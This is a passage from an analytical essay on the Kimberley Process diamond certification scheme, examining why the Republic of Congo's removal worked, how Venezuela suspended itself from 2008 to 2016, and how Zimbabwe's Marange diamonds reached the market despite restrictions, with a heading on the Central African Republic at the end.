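Golan (2004) reported in August, in *RoC Bows to Kimberly Ruling, Halts Diamond Exports*, that President Denis Sassou Nguesso had promised to rid the diamond trade of smugglers. In September the Participation Committee set criteria for Congo's return. The government agreed to meet them and send evidence as soon as possible, but this took three years.

KP officials described the reforms only in general terms. Stéphane Chardon, who chaired the working group that handled the readmission, said in *Blood Diamonds No Longer Congo-Brazzaville's Best Friend* (Deibert, 2007) that a country needs a legal framework, controls on imports, exports and the issuing of certificates, and the ability to trace diamonds from mine to export. Congo's communication minister, Alain Akouala, said that new controls made the stones easy to track.

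Congo faced a harder test for readmission than it had in 2003, because this time the KP looked at more than the law. Experts visited the country before the November 2007 Plenary, and Karel Kovanda, the European Commission official who chaired the KP that year, told Reuters that they had found significant progress. He said the remaining issues were "a matter of administrative measures rather than fundamental compliance".

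Readmission still depended on missing documents when the Plenary met in Brussels from 5 to 8 November. It was still undecided on the final morning, when the Congolese delegation arrived with "the last document or two", as Kovanda put it in AFP's *Congo readmitted to Kimberley Process against blood diamonds*. The Plenary then approved it, according to the communiqué of the Kimberley Process (2007).

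In *Congo's Diamond Industry Let Back Into Kimberly Process*, Annie Dunnebacke of Global Witness agreed that Congo had made a lot of progress, but told Hennessy that porous borders and weak controls still made smuggling possible in the region. The removal stopped Congo from issuing KP certificates for other countries' diamonds, and the government reformed. It is much harder to establish whether the removal reduced smuggling in Central Africa.

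### Why removal worked

The Republic of Congo was mainly a transit country, so buyers lost almost nothing when it was removed. The same stones could leave legally through the Democratic Republic of Congo, which would collect the export tax. But if a large producer were removed, its diamonds would have no other legal way out, and the cutters and traders who depend on them would have a reason to oppose the ban.

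The discrepancy was also hard to dispute, because Congo's exports were nearly a hundred times its estimated output and no plausible correction could explain the gap. If exports had been only 20 per cent above the estimate, Congo could have blamed the estimate, and a sympathetic government could have asked for more study. Participants could also act without agreeing on whether soldiers had committed abuses or how to define a conflict diamond.

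Congo had little support. The neighbour with the largest stake had complained, and Switzerland, which had been receiving the parcels, had also raised concerns. This mattered more than usual because Martin removed Congo from the list by notice. If a Chair did the same to a major producer, some importing governments would probably ignore the notice.

Finally, reform cost the state little. Mvouo put annual tax income from diamonds at no more than about $736,000, and at the DRC's average price, 55,000 carats would sell for only about $1.3 million. The people who had profited from the transit trade stood to lose much more, but the government had little reason to resist reform for their sake. By reforming, it could hope to regain a legal market for any mines it developed and improve its reputation with investors. Akouala presented the readmission in those terms, saying "we need to do business".

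## Why was Venezuela allowed to suspend itself?

In June 2008 Venezuela announced that it would stop trading rough diamonds for two years but stay in the KP. Other participants accepted this because it spared them a fight over expulsion. Venezuela gave up very little, since it had not legally exported a diamond for about three years. The suspension lasted eight years instead of two, and Venezuela has not recorded an export since.

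### Mining without exports

Venezuela was in the KP from the start and at first followed the rules. Three ministries issued the necessary regulations in May 2003, and the government submitted the required statistics for about a year, according to Other Facets' *Venezuela Shames Kimberley* (2008). In January 2005 the government split its energy and mines ministry in two and gave responsibility for diamonds to a new ministry. The KP lost contact with Venezuela soon afterwards.

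Partnership Africa Canada (PAC) dated the last official exports to January 2005 in one report and to March in another. *Venezuela*, a page on the Kimberley Process website, lists four export certificates for 2005 and none for any later year.

Mining continued, much of it illegally. In 2005 President Hugo Chávez's government declared an end to small-scale mining in the Caroní river basin, which covers nearly all of southern Bolívar state and much of the continent's best diamond territory. The government justified the ban on environmental grounds, blaming miners for the silt filling the reservoir behind the country's main hydroelectric dam, according to Rapaport's *Battleground in Venezuela*. Illegal miners could hardly take their stones to a government office for a certificate. Dealers had their own reasons to avoid officials, which Other Facets' *Diamond Controls in Venezuela* (2006) lists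 as high taxes, ineffective currency controls and inept bureaucracy.

In October 2006 PAC sent researchers to Caracas, the mining areas and towns of Bolívar, and Boa Vista in Brazil. They saw busy diamond mines around Icabarú, surveyed dealers in the border town of Santa Elena de Uairén, and found illicit buyers working openly in Ciudad Bolívar. PAC published the results that November as *The Lost World*. *The Lost World* estimated that Venezuela mined about 150,000 carats a year, whereas official exports had totalled only 33,000 carats in four years of KP membership. It concluded that smugglers were taking all current production out of the country.

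The estimate was probably rough, because nobody was counting what scattered diggers found. Two years later, Global Witness and Partnership Africa Canada's *Loupe Holes* (2008) put production at 200,000 carats. But Venezuela's official figures also point to smuggling. They show 27,598 carats mined in 2006 and no exports. From 2005 to 2010, recorded production exceeded recorded exports by about 93,000 carats. The 2005 production figure is suspect because its dollar value matches the 2006 value to the cent, but excluding that year still leaves about 61,000 carats unexplained.

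Most of the stones left through Santa Elena, crossed into Brazil and went on to Guyana, whose official diamond exports had risen steeply. Global Witness cited arrests of Venezuelan smugglers in Brazil as confirmation of PAC's account. KP teams inspected Brazil and Guyana, but neither went near the Venezuelan border. Any sanction on Venezuela would have had a limited effect, because smugglers could get Guyanese certificates instead of Venezuelan ones.

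### Waiting for an invitation

In 2005 and 2006, the KP's working groups sent letters and emails to Caracas, without result. Days after PAC published its findings, the Plenary in Gaborone called for a review mission (Kimberley Process, *Final Communiqué*, 2006). But the mission needed Venezuela's consent, and Venezuela did not reply. Meanwhile, the European Commission, which chaired the KP in 2007, told PAC that it should not have published its report.

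An Angolan delegate, Alberto Fançony, finally made contact with Venezuela. He travelled there before the June 2007 Intersessional in Brussels and brought the vice-minister of mines, Iván Hernández, to the meeting. Hernández denied PAC's charges and claimed that Venezuela had produced no diamonds for more than a year. That claim is hard to reconcile with the official figures, which show production in 2006 and 14,503 carats mined in 2007. He also refused a review mission, calling it an infringement of sovereignty.

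By October, Venezuela was the only participant that had not agreed to a review visit, according to Global Witness' *Kimberley Process Must Expel Venezuela* (2007). In November it submitted its overdue reports and, under pressure from African delegations, invited the KP to visit in the first quarter of 2008. Near the end of that quarter, the Venezuelan embassy in Angola apologised for the delay and proposed a visit between mid-April and mid-June. The KP chose 6 May and the team began making plans, but Venezuela stopped responding again and the date passed without a visit.

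PAC first called for Venezuela's expulsion in 2006, then held back during 2007, hoping engagement would work better. It revisited the border in May 2008, found the smuggling unchanged and renewed its call. By mid-June the KP's civil society members were demanding immediate expulsion, as International Mining's *Venezuela accused of weakening efforts to control conflict diamonds* (2008) reported.

Some in the KP thought Venezuela deserved more patience because its smuggled stones were unlikely to be conflict diamonds. Ian Smillie, then PAC's research coordinator, replied that the same was true of Russian and Canadian diamonds, yet both countries had to meet the standards. He also complained of a double standard, because foreign experts were checking every shipment from Ghana while Venezuela received polite notes. He was right that the rules made no exception for peaceful countries. But few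 governments had a commercial reason to press the matter. At the official 2006 price of about $55 a carat, 150,000 carats would be worth some $8 million, less than a tenth of 1 per cent of world production.

### The arrangement made in New Delhi

On 18 June 2008, Venezuela's ambassador to India told the Intersessional in New Delhi that his country was suspending itself for at least two years. According to Golan's *Venezuela Suspends Itself from the Kimberley Process* (2008), diplomats led by the European Commission had persuaded Venezuela to do this rather than wait for the others to force it out.

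The Plenary recorded the terms in November, after a team from the Indian Chair visited Venezuela (Kimberley Process (2008)). Venezuela would neither export nor import rough diamonds. It would report its production, and it could resume trade only after a review mission. It kept all its other rights, including its place in meetings and working groups. The Plenary only "took note" of Venezuela's own decision, so participants did not have to agree on a sanction or declare that Venezuela had broken the rules.

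The arrangement let the KP avoid a complicated expulsion and a good deal of bad publicity, as Rapaport's *Venezuela's Defection* explained. Gaetano Cavalieri, president of the jewellery confederation CIBJO, called Venezuela's move "clever and commendable" because it spared the industry embarrassment. Even the NGOs that had just demanded expulsion reportedly found the arrangement satisfactory at that stage.

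The KP probably would not have expelled Venezuela if it had waited a little longer, although Alex Yearsley of Global Witness believed it would have. The Participation Committee had spent a year debating penalties short of expulsion without agreeing on any, and Venezuela could have vetoed its own removal at a Plenary. Still, after what had happened to the Republic of Congo, Venezuela could not be certain that its veto would protect it. By suspending itself, it avoided that risk, a formal finding of non-compliance, and the need to apply for readmission.

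India acted on the announcement in December 2008, when its trade directorate prohibited imports of rough diamonds from Venezuela and exports to it, according to The Financial Express' *India bans rough diamond trade with Venezuela* (2008). The president of the World Federation of Diamond Bourses told its 29 member exchanges to avoid Venezuelan stones. But these measures closed a legal channel that Venezuela had not used since 2005. In 2006, PAC had remarked that the country had "in fact, suspended itself" by issuing no certificates, as Diamond World's *Expel Venezuela from KPCS* reported. The 2008 announcement formalized a suspension that already existed in practice.

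### Why Brazil's halt was different

Brazil had stopped its own exports two years earlier, with much better results. PAC reported in May 2005 that fraud had undermined Brazil's certificates. The government denied everything and used that November's Plenary to denounce PAC. In February 2006 federal police arrested several people PAC had named, and also the official who had written the government's rebuttal. After PAC published a second report in April, Brazil halted all diamond exports, reviewed its records, and found that 49 of the 147 certificates it had ever issued were fraudulent.

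In June Brazil's government formally apologised to Partnership Africa Canada (PAC). It issued new diamond regulations and had resumed exports by October. The KP did not send a review team until June, and the team had not finished its report when trade restarted. PAC's *Killing Kimberley?* called the KP "little more than a bystander". Brazil's reforms were still open to question, and PAC wanted an urgent review of the new regulations.

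Brazil's halt put pressure on the people who could fix the problem. Legitimate exporters were losing sales every month, so they had a reason to want credible certificates quickly. The police were already investigating, and the government had accepted that the fraud was real. In Venezuela, no legal exporter was losing business, and officials still denied that any smuggling occurred. Industry observers told Rapaport privately that some officials might be in no hurry to return to the KP, because compliance would end their bribes.

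The best argument for self-suspension is speed. A country can stop its exports in a day, without a vote, and other governments can enforce the halt at their own borders. Self-suspension may also keep a proud government talking. Karel Kovanda, the KP's Chair in 2007, considered Venezuela's return to negotiations the main achievement.

But a country that suspends itself does not have to admit what went wrong or commit to a timetable for fixing it. Yearsley asked how the KP could still put pressure on Venezuela once the country had left the trade, and who would monitor the diamonds people were still mining there. The KP had no good answer to either question. That November it adopted guidelines for serious non-compliance, but they left Venezuela under its separate arrangement.

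Self-suspension ended the argument over expelling Venezuela but did not bring it back into compliance. Expulsion would have taken away Venezuela's veto, but it might not have reduced the smuggling either, because smugglers could still have obtained certificates from Guyana.

### From two years to eight

When the two years ended in 2010, Venezuela had not qualified to resume trade. The Participation Committee was concerned that Venezuela was not complying and urged it to meet its commitments "as a matter of urgency", according to the Kimberley Process' *Final Communique 2010 Jerusalem* (2010). NGOs boycotted the Plenary in Kinshasa in late 2011, citing Venezuela's rule-breaking and problems in Zimbabwe and Côte d'Ivoire.

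In 2012, when Venezuela's official diamond production was zero, the journalist Girish Gupta followed the smuggling route and photographed miners at Icabarú. A trader in Santa Elena told him that the KP had made it slightly harder to smuggle diamonds and get them certified, and added, "But we do" (Caracas Chronicles, *The Venezuela-Guyana Blood Diamond Trail*, 2012).

The KP set new terms at its 2012 Plenary in Washington, and Venezuela did not meet those either. The 2013 Plenary attributed the failure to "unforeseen circumstances". It demanded a review mission, which had also been a condition in 2008. By then participants no longer described the arrangement consistently. The 2008 Plenary had called it a separation, while the KP's 2013 report to the UN General Assembly called it a withdrawal. The 2013 Plenary referred to a decision to suspend production, although Venezuela had reported producing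 about 19,000 carats from 2008 to 2010.

Ahmed Bin Sulayem of the United Arab Emirates, who chaired the KP in 2016, made Venezuela's return a central aim. He visited the country early in his term (Brummer, 2016, *Venezuela Expects to Rejoin Kimberley Process*). Venezuela now had more reason to cooperate, because falling oil prices had left it short of money and food, and the government wanted investment in its southern mining region. In November the Plenary in Dubai welcomed it back. The Venezuelan government described the decision as unanimous (Arab News, 2016, *Venezuela rejoins global group against 'blood diamonds'*).

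The terms were easier than in 2008 and 2013, when the Plenary had required a review mission before Venezuela could trade. This time Venezuela promised to host a review visit within six months after exports resumed, and to invite Ukraine to take part, according to the UN General Assembly's *The role of diamonds in fuelling conflict* (2017). The KP's civil society coalition, which might have objected loudly, stayed away from all KP meetings that year because of other concerns.

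### Since the readmission

On paper, Venezuela never resumed exports, so the deadline for the review visit never started to run. The KP's figures show no Venezuelan exports from 2006 to 2025. Recorded production was zero from 2011 to 2019, then 794 carats in 2020, 457 in 2021 and 1,665 in 2022. It has been zero since 2023.

The KP's website says the voluntary suspension lasted from 2008 to 2016 but lists Venezuela's date of entry as 2021. It does not explain the 2021 date, which matches neither the country's original membership in 2003 nor its readmission in 2016. The small production figures suggest that officials had started recording some mining again by 2020, but they do not establish that Venezuela's status changed in 2021.

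The zeros are not good evidence that mining stopped. In 2016 President Nicolás Maduro opened an area larger than Portugal to the mining of gold and other minerals (*Gold mining in Southern Venezuela*). Two years later the campaign group SOS Orinoco used satellite images to identify at least 15 mining sites inside Canaima National Park and 18 more within 11 kilometres of its borders, according to Caracas Chronicles' *How the Lost World was Lost* (2018). The images do not show how much of this mining is for diamonds, and much of it is surely for gold. Venezuela may still produce tens of thousands of carats a year or only a few thousand, and it is impossible to tell which from the KP's statistics.

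## Why could the Kimberley Process neither expel Zimbabwe nor keep its Marange diamonds off the market?

Zimbabwe and its allies could veto any proposal to suspend Zimbabwe, so in November 2009 participants settled for a plan that kept it in the KP but restricted exports from one diamond field, Marange. Approving regular exports from Marange now required consensus too, so Zimbabwe's critics could block them, and did for most of the next two years. Diamonds still reached the market because soldiers smuggled them, the KP's Chair twice authorised exports without consensus, and some buyers were willing to take them. On 1 November 2011 participants let the two main mines export, on terms much like those that the United States, Canada and the European Union had rejected in June.

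### The diamond rush and the army

Villagers found diamonds at Chiadzwa, in the Marange district of eastern Zimbabwe, in June 2006. The economy was collapsing, and President Robert Mugabe's party, ZANU-PF, declared the fields open to anyone who wanted to dig. By October 2008 more than 35,000 people were mining or buying stones there, according to Human Rights Watch's *Diamonds in the Rough* (June 2009). The government had sent in police in late 2006, but officers joined the trade, and some killed and tortured miners. A KP review mission in 2007 nevertheless concluded that Zimbabwe met the minimum requirements, according to International Crisis Group's *Time to Rethink the Kimberley Process* (2010).

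On 27 October 2008 the army launched Operation Hakudzokwi ("No Return") to take over the fields. For three weeks soldiers fired on miners at work and on people in their villages. Human Rights Watch interviewed more than 100 people in February 2009 and concluded that the army had killed more than 200. A total of about that size is believable, because the morgue at Mutare Hospital took in 107 bodies from Marange between 1 and 12 November, many with visible bullet wounds, and the hospital eventually turned away trucks carrying more.

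Soldiers then organised miners into syndicates and forced villagers, including children, to dig. The army rotated its brigades through Marange, which Human Rights Watch interpreted as a way to reward front-line units whose loyalty ZANU-PF needed. A trade ban would therefore have to influence soldiers who could sell diamonds without a certificate and whom the ruling party could not risk upsetting.

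### What the 2009 review mission found

KP inspectors visited Zimbabwe again from 30 June to 4 July 2009. They saw soldiers using civilians to mine illegally, and heard consistently that the diamonds left through Mozambique, which was not in the KP. The Associated Press obtained the inspectors' confidential report, and the Mail & Guardian published its account in *Diamond watchdog gives Zim time to comply* (2009). Miners told the inspectors that soldiers let them keep only 10 per cent of the proceeds, and each miner in one group reported seeing people killed. Women said that officers had raped them repeatedly in custody.

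The inspectors also found that Zimbabwe's trade figures did not match those of the European Community and the United Arab Emirates. *Final KP Review Mission Report Calls Zimbabwe to Suspend Self from KP* (Golan 2009) puts the gap at 205,845 carats in 2007 and 470,084 carats in 2008, or 30 and 59 per cent of the country's production. Because government bodies were directly involved in removing diamonds from Marange, the inspectors held Zimbabwe itself responsible for the smuggling. They wanted it to admit non-compliance and suspend its own trade, as Venezuela had done a year earlier. They also asked the Participation Committee to consider suspending Zimbabwe for at least six months.

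Zimbabwe and its allies answered that these were not conflict diamonds because no rebels were involved. They were right under the KP's definition. Many governments and companies also held that state violence lay outside the scheme's mandate, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Zimbabwe diamond export ban ends, despite objections*. Human Rights Watch considered this reading too narrow, arguing that concern for human rights is implicit in the founding text. The preamble mentions gross human rights violations, but only those committed in conflicts fuelled by conflict diamonds.

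The critics had a stronger argument based on the KP's rules on internal controls. Ian Smillie, one of the KP's architects, said in VOA's *Zimbabwe's Marange Diamonds Put Kimberley Process to the Test* (2011) that participants need good controls and credible penalties for smuggling, and that Zimbabwe had neither. This argument works under the existing definition of conflict diamonds, and the KP had removed the Republic of Congo in 2004 for failed controls alone. International Crisis Group's view that the KP had no legal basis for banning Marange's exports therefore seems too sweeping.

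But the argument about controls could also help Zimbabwe. Once a mine had fences, guards and proper records, it was hard to refuse its exports on the grounds of poor controls, regardless of what soldiers were doing a few kilometres away.

### The Joint Work Plan

Participants discussed the findings at the November 2009 Plenary in Swakopmund, Namibia. JCK later reported that feeling against Zimbabwe was strong enough to make suspension a serious possibility. But Namibia, an ally of Zimbabwe, held the chair, and Zimbabwe could object to any proposal against it. Nobody appears to have put suspension to a formal decision.

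Instead, the Plenary adopted a Joint Work Plan with Zimbabwe's agreement. The Kimberley Process' *Administrative Decision* (2009) recorded "credible indications of significant non-compliance" and attached the plan, whose main terms were:

- A monitor acceptable to both sides would examine and certify every Marange shipment before export.
- The army would withdraw in phases, as private investors moved in and secured their sites.
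- An independent auditor would reconcile production and sales for 2007 to 2009 by 1 March 2010.
- A follow-up review mission would visit by March 2010.
- Zimbabwe would license small-scale miners and tighten its border with Mozambique.

The KP had never before restricted one area of a country and left the rest free to trade. Zimbabwe's other two diamond mines, Murowa and River Ranch, were small and met the requirements. But the mines minister, Obert Mpofu, stopped their exports too, until August 2010.

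The plan set no final date for the army to leave. Global Witness objected that the plan ignored the army's part in mining and smuggling, while Susanne Emond of Partnership Africa Canada thought it would improve matters if Zimbabwe kept its word. Most usefully, the plan blocked each Marange shipment by default, as had been done with Ghana's supervised exports. Zimbabwe may have consented because it wanted to avoid something worse and expected to pass the monitor's checks quickly.

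### Who blocked what

Over the next two years participants repeatedly tried to agree on when, and under what conditions, Marange could export.

| Attempt | Who blocked it | Rule for Marange exports afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Tel Aviv, June 2010 | The US, Canada and Australia | No exports |
| St Petersburg, July 2010 | Nobody | Two supervised sales, then a review |
| Jerusalem, November 2010 | Canada, Australia and the EU | No exports, though Zimbabwe disagreed |
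| Written procedure, January 2011 | Namibia, according to the new Chair | No exports |
| Chair's notice, March 2011 | The Chair did not seek consensus | Disputed |
| Dubai text, April 2011 | Zimbabwe | Disputed |
| Kinshasa, June 2011 | The US, Canada and the EU | Disputed |
| Kinshasa, November 2011 | Nobody | Two mines could export, others after inspection |

### Tel Aviv and St Petersburg, 2010

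The KP chose Abbey Chikane, its first Chair, as monitor. After a visit in March 2010, he reported that the two companies licensed to mine at Marange, Mbada and Canadile, did not yet meet the standards. In early June he concluded that Zimbabwe had met the minimum requirements and recommended certifying the diamonds. Human Rights Watch disagreed in *Deliberate Chaos*, published that month. It found that killings had become less common, but that soldiers still controlled most of the fields and forced people to dig. The police and army had closed the area to its researchers, who relied on more than 30 interviews elsewhere.

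The authorities also pursued one of Chikane's sources after his visit. Farai Maguwu, the director of a Zimbabwean research group, told him about smuggling and abuses on 25 May. Two days later police and intelligence agents went to Maguwu's office. They then beat and detained his relatives, and he gave himself up on 3 June.

When participants met in Tel Aviv from 21 to 23 June, most African governments, India, China and Russia wanted to accept Chikane's verdict. The United States, Canada and Australia refused, and all-night talks failed. Zimbabwe had some grounds for complaint, because the work plan required the monitor's certificate but did not expressly require a new consensus as well. But the plan also told participants to review its implementation at this meeting, and Zimbabwe had not done much of what it required. The army was still in Marange, and the audit due in March was unfinished.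 Without an agreement, the ban stayed in place. According to Global Witness, the NGOs called this the "least bad" result.

Zimbabwe threatened to export without certificates, and Namibia's diamond commissioner threatened to take his country out of the KP, according to JCK's *Kimberley Process Strikes Deal With Zimbabwe* (2010). Participants tried again to reach agreement in St Petersburg in mid-July. Golan (2010), in *Squeezing Out the St. Petersburg Zimbabwe Agreement*, wrote that heavy pressure from the diamond industry and African governments moved the objectors, and that the American delegation was split among three positions. The Movement for Democratic Change (MDC), formerly Mugabe's opposition and by then his partner in government, also asked Western countries to relent because Zimbabwe needed the money. Continuing to veto sales in the interest of Zimbabweans was probably awkward when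 both of the country's main parties wanted the sales.

The deal of 15 July let Zimbabwe hold two supervised sales of diamonds mined since 28 May. According to Rapaport's *KP Reaches Agreement with Zimbabwe* (2010), a review mission would inspect the fields during the second sale, and the monitor would then decide on further exports. Human Rights Watch (2010) described a tougher condition, that all later exports depended on clear progress in ending smuggling and abuses. Zimbabwean campaigners also gained an official role in reporting to the KP, called the Local Focal Point. The authorities had released Maguwu on 12 July, and a magistrate dropped the charges against him in October.

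The auctions took place in August and September. One Indian company, Surat Diamond Sourcing Limited, bought 83 per cent of the diamonds at the August auction. The Rapaport trading network told its more than 10,000 members to stay away and threatened to expel any who took part, but Zimbabwe's government said it could easily find buyers in Asia and Russia.

The review mission visited Marange in August and returned divided. Several members told JCK that conditions had improved substantially, and one called the visit a "great day for the KP". The NGO members complained that officials had obstructed them, but others on the team considered the obstruction minor. In its report, the mission noted some improvement but judged Marange as a whole far from compliant, according to Other Facets' *The Kimberley Process Derails over Zimbabwe* (2011).

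### Two more failures

At the Jerusalem Plenary in November 2010, the United States reportedly accepted wording that would have allowed exports. Canada, Australia and the European Union blocked it, according to JCK's *Kimberley Process Plenary Again Ends in Stalemate*. Resentment that some governments had negotiated without the rest apparently contributed to the deadlock.

In Global Witness' *Conflict diamond scheme must resolve Zimbabwe impasse*, the civil society coalition acknowledged the new controls inside the company compounds but objected that they covered only 3 per cent of the diamond fields. It also argued that the KP certifies countries, not individual mines. Zimbabwe's supporters could reply that the KP had already abandoned that principle at Swakopmund, when it restricted one field but not the others.

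Mpofu insisted that the KP had cleared the exports. The KP's Israeli Chair, Boaz Hirsch, said it had not and that the work plan still bound Zimbabwe. Chikane then reportedly returned to certify more Marange stones without authorisation. Global Witness (2010) urged Indian and Emirati traders to refuse them. Dealers from Surat, India's main cutting centre, had bought diamonds worth $153 million at an auction that month, but the shipment was held up in Dubai.

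Negotiators next produced a text that allowed the two mines to export but included a "violence clause", a procedure for stopping exports if violence returned. The United States had pressed for the clause, and Zimbabwe thought it made stopping exports too easy. Hirsch declared this agreement ratified in January 2011, and his successor, Mathieu Yamba, reopened it the next month over Namibia's disputed objection.

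If Namibia, an ally of Zimbabwe, did object in time, its veto kept Marange's diamonds off the legal market. That would have been consistent with Zimbabwe's own position, since *Zimbabwe diamonds saga takes another twist* (Rukuni, 2011) reports that Zimbabwe had itself turned down the conditional offer because it wanted exports without conditions. Zimbabwe could wait if it expected better terms later, or if it was selling the diamonds anyway.

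### Yamba's two notices

Yamba's notice of 19 March 2011 covered Mbada and Canadile, including their stockpiles, except for stones from 2007 to 2009. He added that if the Working Group on Monitoring could not agree on the remaining terms, exports would continue until it did.

Yamba was right that there was no consensus, but this did not give him the authority to decide alone. His opponents cited a November 2010 decision under which the Chair represents the participants' "collective will".

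Stéphane Chardon, the EU official who chaired the monitoring group, replied that more consultations were needed before anyone could trade Marange diamonds under the KP. *Without Members Approval, KP Chair Authorizes Resumption of Zimbabwe Exports* (Kuriyan, 2011) reported that the United States had warned the UAE, South Africa and India that it would name the buyers. The United States could also use its own sanctions, which already covered the state mining company, a partner in both mines. Canada, Australia and Israel protested too.

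The monitoring group met in Dubai in April to find a compromise and dropped most of the terms Zimbabwe disliked, including the violence clause. Zimbabwe did not attend and later rejected the compromise. In a letter quoted by JCK, Chardon complained of Zimbabwe's "apparent disinterest" in any constructive discussion. By June, South Africa had imported at least one parcel of Marange diamonds.

The Intersessional in Kinshasa that month ended the same way. Most governments supported a text allowing exports, but the United States, Canada and the EU objected. On 23 June Yamba issued the text anyway, as a Chair's notice. It began "Plenary endorses exports", although the meeting was not a Plenary and the participants had not agreed. Mpofu told Reuters that he would now sell Zimbabwe's diamonds.

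### Who obeyed the Chair

South Africa accepted the June notice, but by August the United States, Canada, the EU, Switzerland, Israel, India and the UAE had not, according to Other Facets. The World Diamond Council told traders to deal only in stones whose certificates followed the KP's consensus decisions, and De Beers advised its clients to be careful, JCK reported. India had argued for exports at Tel Aviv and its cutters badly wanted the stones, which makes its refusal the most striking. Apparently India was at first unwilling to ignore the rules, even though it had pressed to change them.

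The UAE held the $153 million shipment only until 29 June, when it released the diamonds with the monitoring group's approval, according to NewsDay's *Zim diamonds set for India*. In early August, Indian customs were blocking 14 Marange parcels in Dubai, apparently from the same shipment, and would not accept their certificates (Kuriyan (2011), *India Blocking Dubai Shipment, Won't Accept Good's KP Certificates*). India's commerce ministry later let the shipment in.

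Importers could also break the ban without admitting it. The diamond consultant Chaim Even-Zohar told VOA that traders might mix Marange stones with others and re-export them with valid certificates.

### The Kinshasa decision of November 2011

Participants finally agreed on a text brokered by the EU at the Plenary in Kinshasa on 1 November 2011. It closely resembled Yamba's June notice. Both documents allowed Mbada and Marange Resources, the new name for Canadile, to export immediately, required checks before any other mine could export, and named the same two monitors, Chikane and the World Diamond Council's Mark Van Bockstael.

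The new arrangement differed modestly from the June notice. Under the notice, the Chair would have settled disagreements between the monitors himself, but now the monitoring group would advise him. Zimbabwe also promised to report on smuggling and small-scale mining, and local campaigners would have access to the fields. The arrangement would last until the 2012 Plenary, according to the World Diamond Council (2011).

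So the objectors had restored the consensus procedure and gained little else. Almost everyone already agreed in principle that the two mines could export, and diamonds were leaving anyway, so it was hard to hold out over safeguards. The United States may also have conceded because it wanted to chair the KP in 2012. Participants had failed to agree on its candidacy in June. In *Agreement Reached on Zimbabwe Rough Diamond Exports*, Golan (2011) understood that the US concession on Marange cleared the way, and the same Plenary gave the United States the post. The timing suggests a bargain but does not prove one, since the Americans had reportedly accepted a text allowing exports a year earlier.

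The civil society coalition said the KP had thrown away its main leverage. Global Witness explained that the decision no longer tied exports to the army's withdrawal, and that the Local Focal Point lost the official status meant to protect activists from arrest. The decision also left open what should happen to the stones that soldiers and miners had dug up during the worst violence.

The approved mines could again export by default, and Zimbabwe or any of its friends could veto a new restriction. On 17 November the monitors approved a third mine, operated by the Chinese company Anjin. A year later the Washington Plenary ended the special monitoring. According to Rubel & Ménasché's *No change to conflict diamonds*, Gillian Milovanovic, the American Chair, said that Zimbabwe had done what was required and made a serious effort.

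### How much were the diamonds worth?

Estimates of Marange's value vary widely, and the high ones are hard to believe. In July 2010 the government said it had stockpiled more than 4 million carats, though Mpofu spoke of 6 million ready for export. The Independent reported that the 4 million carats were worth an estimated $1.7 billion, or about $425 a carat. At the first supervised auction, a month later, Zimbabwe sold 900,000 carats for an estimated $46 million, or $51 a carat, and the government received $30 million of it. At the auction price, 4 million carats would have been worth about $200 million. The low price is plausible because most Marange stones are of industrial quality.

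Later estimates of the stockpile's value were even higher, reaching $5 billion in *Watchdog approves Zimbabwe diamond sales* (2011), an AFP report in the Mail & Guardian. The report also repeats a government claim to have earned $100 million from 400,000 carats in 2010, or $250 a carat. Even at that price, a $5 billion stockpile would have to contain 20 million carats, more than twice what all of Zimbabwe's mines produced in 2011.

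Claims about missing revenue have the same problem. Zimbabwe's central bank said the state was losing $1.2 billion a month. Kabemba (2010) pointed out in *The Kimberley Process and the Chiadzwa Diamonds in Zimbabwe* that world diamond production was worth less than $1 billion a month. In 2009 Human Rights Watch suggested that Marange and other mines could bring in as much as $200 million a month under honest management. At the August 2010 price, earning that much would take almost 4 million carats a month, about twice what Even-Zohar thought Mbada and Canadile were producing.

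The real losses were probably still large for a country that could hardly pay its civil servants. A senior mines official told Human Rights Watch that he believed as much as 60 per cent of Marange's diamonds were smuggled, though he said precise volumes were hard to establish. Other officials said Mbada's staff had secretly moved about 300,000 carats to Harare airport. The government found out only when the company's chairman advertised an auction.

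Official exports grew quickly despite the restrictions. Zimbabwe exported nearly 800,000 carats in 2008 and 7,154,445 in 2011, according to the Ministry of Mines and Mining Development's *Zimbabwe 2011 Annual Report to Kimberley Process Certification Scheme*. Of the 148 certificates Zimbabwe issued for the 2011 exports, 64 were for the UAE and 32 for South Africa. Most of these diamonds must have come from Marange, because the other mines were small. The ministry gives no monthly figures, so it is unclear how many left before the November decision, but Mpofu said in June that exports were continuing.

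The ministry also complained that the restrictions had led it to cancel many certificates, and that some countries' sanctions still hampered exports after November. The ban therefore delayed sales, kept some buyers away and probably lowered prices, but it did not keep the diamonds off the market.

### The campaigners walk out

Relations between Zimbabwe and the NGOs had been poor since Maguwu's arrest, and they broke down at the Kinshasa meeting in June 2011. Mpofu called Chardon a racist and the campaigners "discredited". Other delegations removed the Local Focal Point from the text under discussion. The civil society coalition unanimously passed a vote of no confidence in the KP and left for the last two days of the meeting, the first walkout in the scheme's history. It then boycotted the November Plenary. Yamba replied that he would "continue to work with those who wish so", according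 to the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Politics, Principles and Practice* (2011).

Some people who knew Marange saw value in the KP's role there. Chardon argued that it had contributed to real improvements on the ground, and Claude Kabemba, a critic of the KP's limits, believed that trade under its rules would ensure at least some transparency. Their case is strongest for the two company mines, where even critics of Zimbabwe generally agreed that the violence had stopped. But the killings had peaked in late 2008, a year before the work plan, so the KP was not responsible for the whole decline. Abuse also continued elsewhere in the district. In August 2011 the BBC reported that security forces were running a camp where they tortured civilians and made them dig for diamonds, though the government dismissed the report as "ridiculous".

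Global Witness, which had helped create the KP, resigned as an official observer on 5 December 2011. It accused the KP of failing to deal with conflict diamonds from Côte d'Ivoire, rule-breaking by Venezuela, and violence and corruption in Zimbabwe (Global Witness, 2011). Charmian Gooch, one of its founding directors, wrote that by approving exports from named companies at Marange the KP had become "a cynical corporate accreditation scheme". She now wanted laws that would make diamond companies prove their own supply chains were clean. The rest of the coalition stayed in the KP, and Global Witness promised to keep working with it from outside.

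## What did the suspension of the Central African Republic achieve between 2013 and 2024?

Participants stopped diamond exports from the Central African Republic (CAR) two months after rebels seized power there in March 2013, whereas they had argued over Marange for two years. The suspension ended legal exports for about three years and kept them low afterwards. It hurt miners and licensed traders, but does not seem to have hurt the armed groups much, because they could also live off gold, roadblocks and smuggled diamonds. Part of the south-west could export again from 2016. Participants lifted the remaining restrictions in November 2024, while rebels were still fighting near some of the mines.

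### The decision of May 2013

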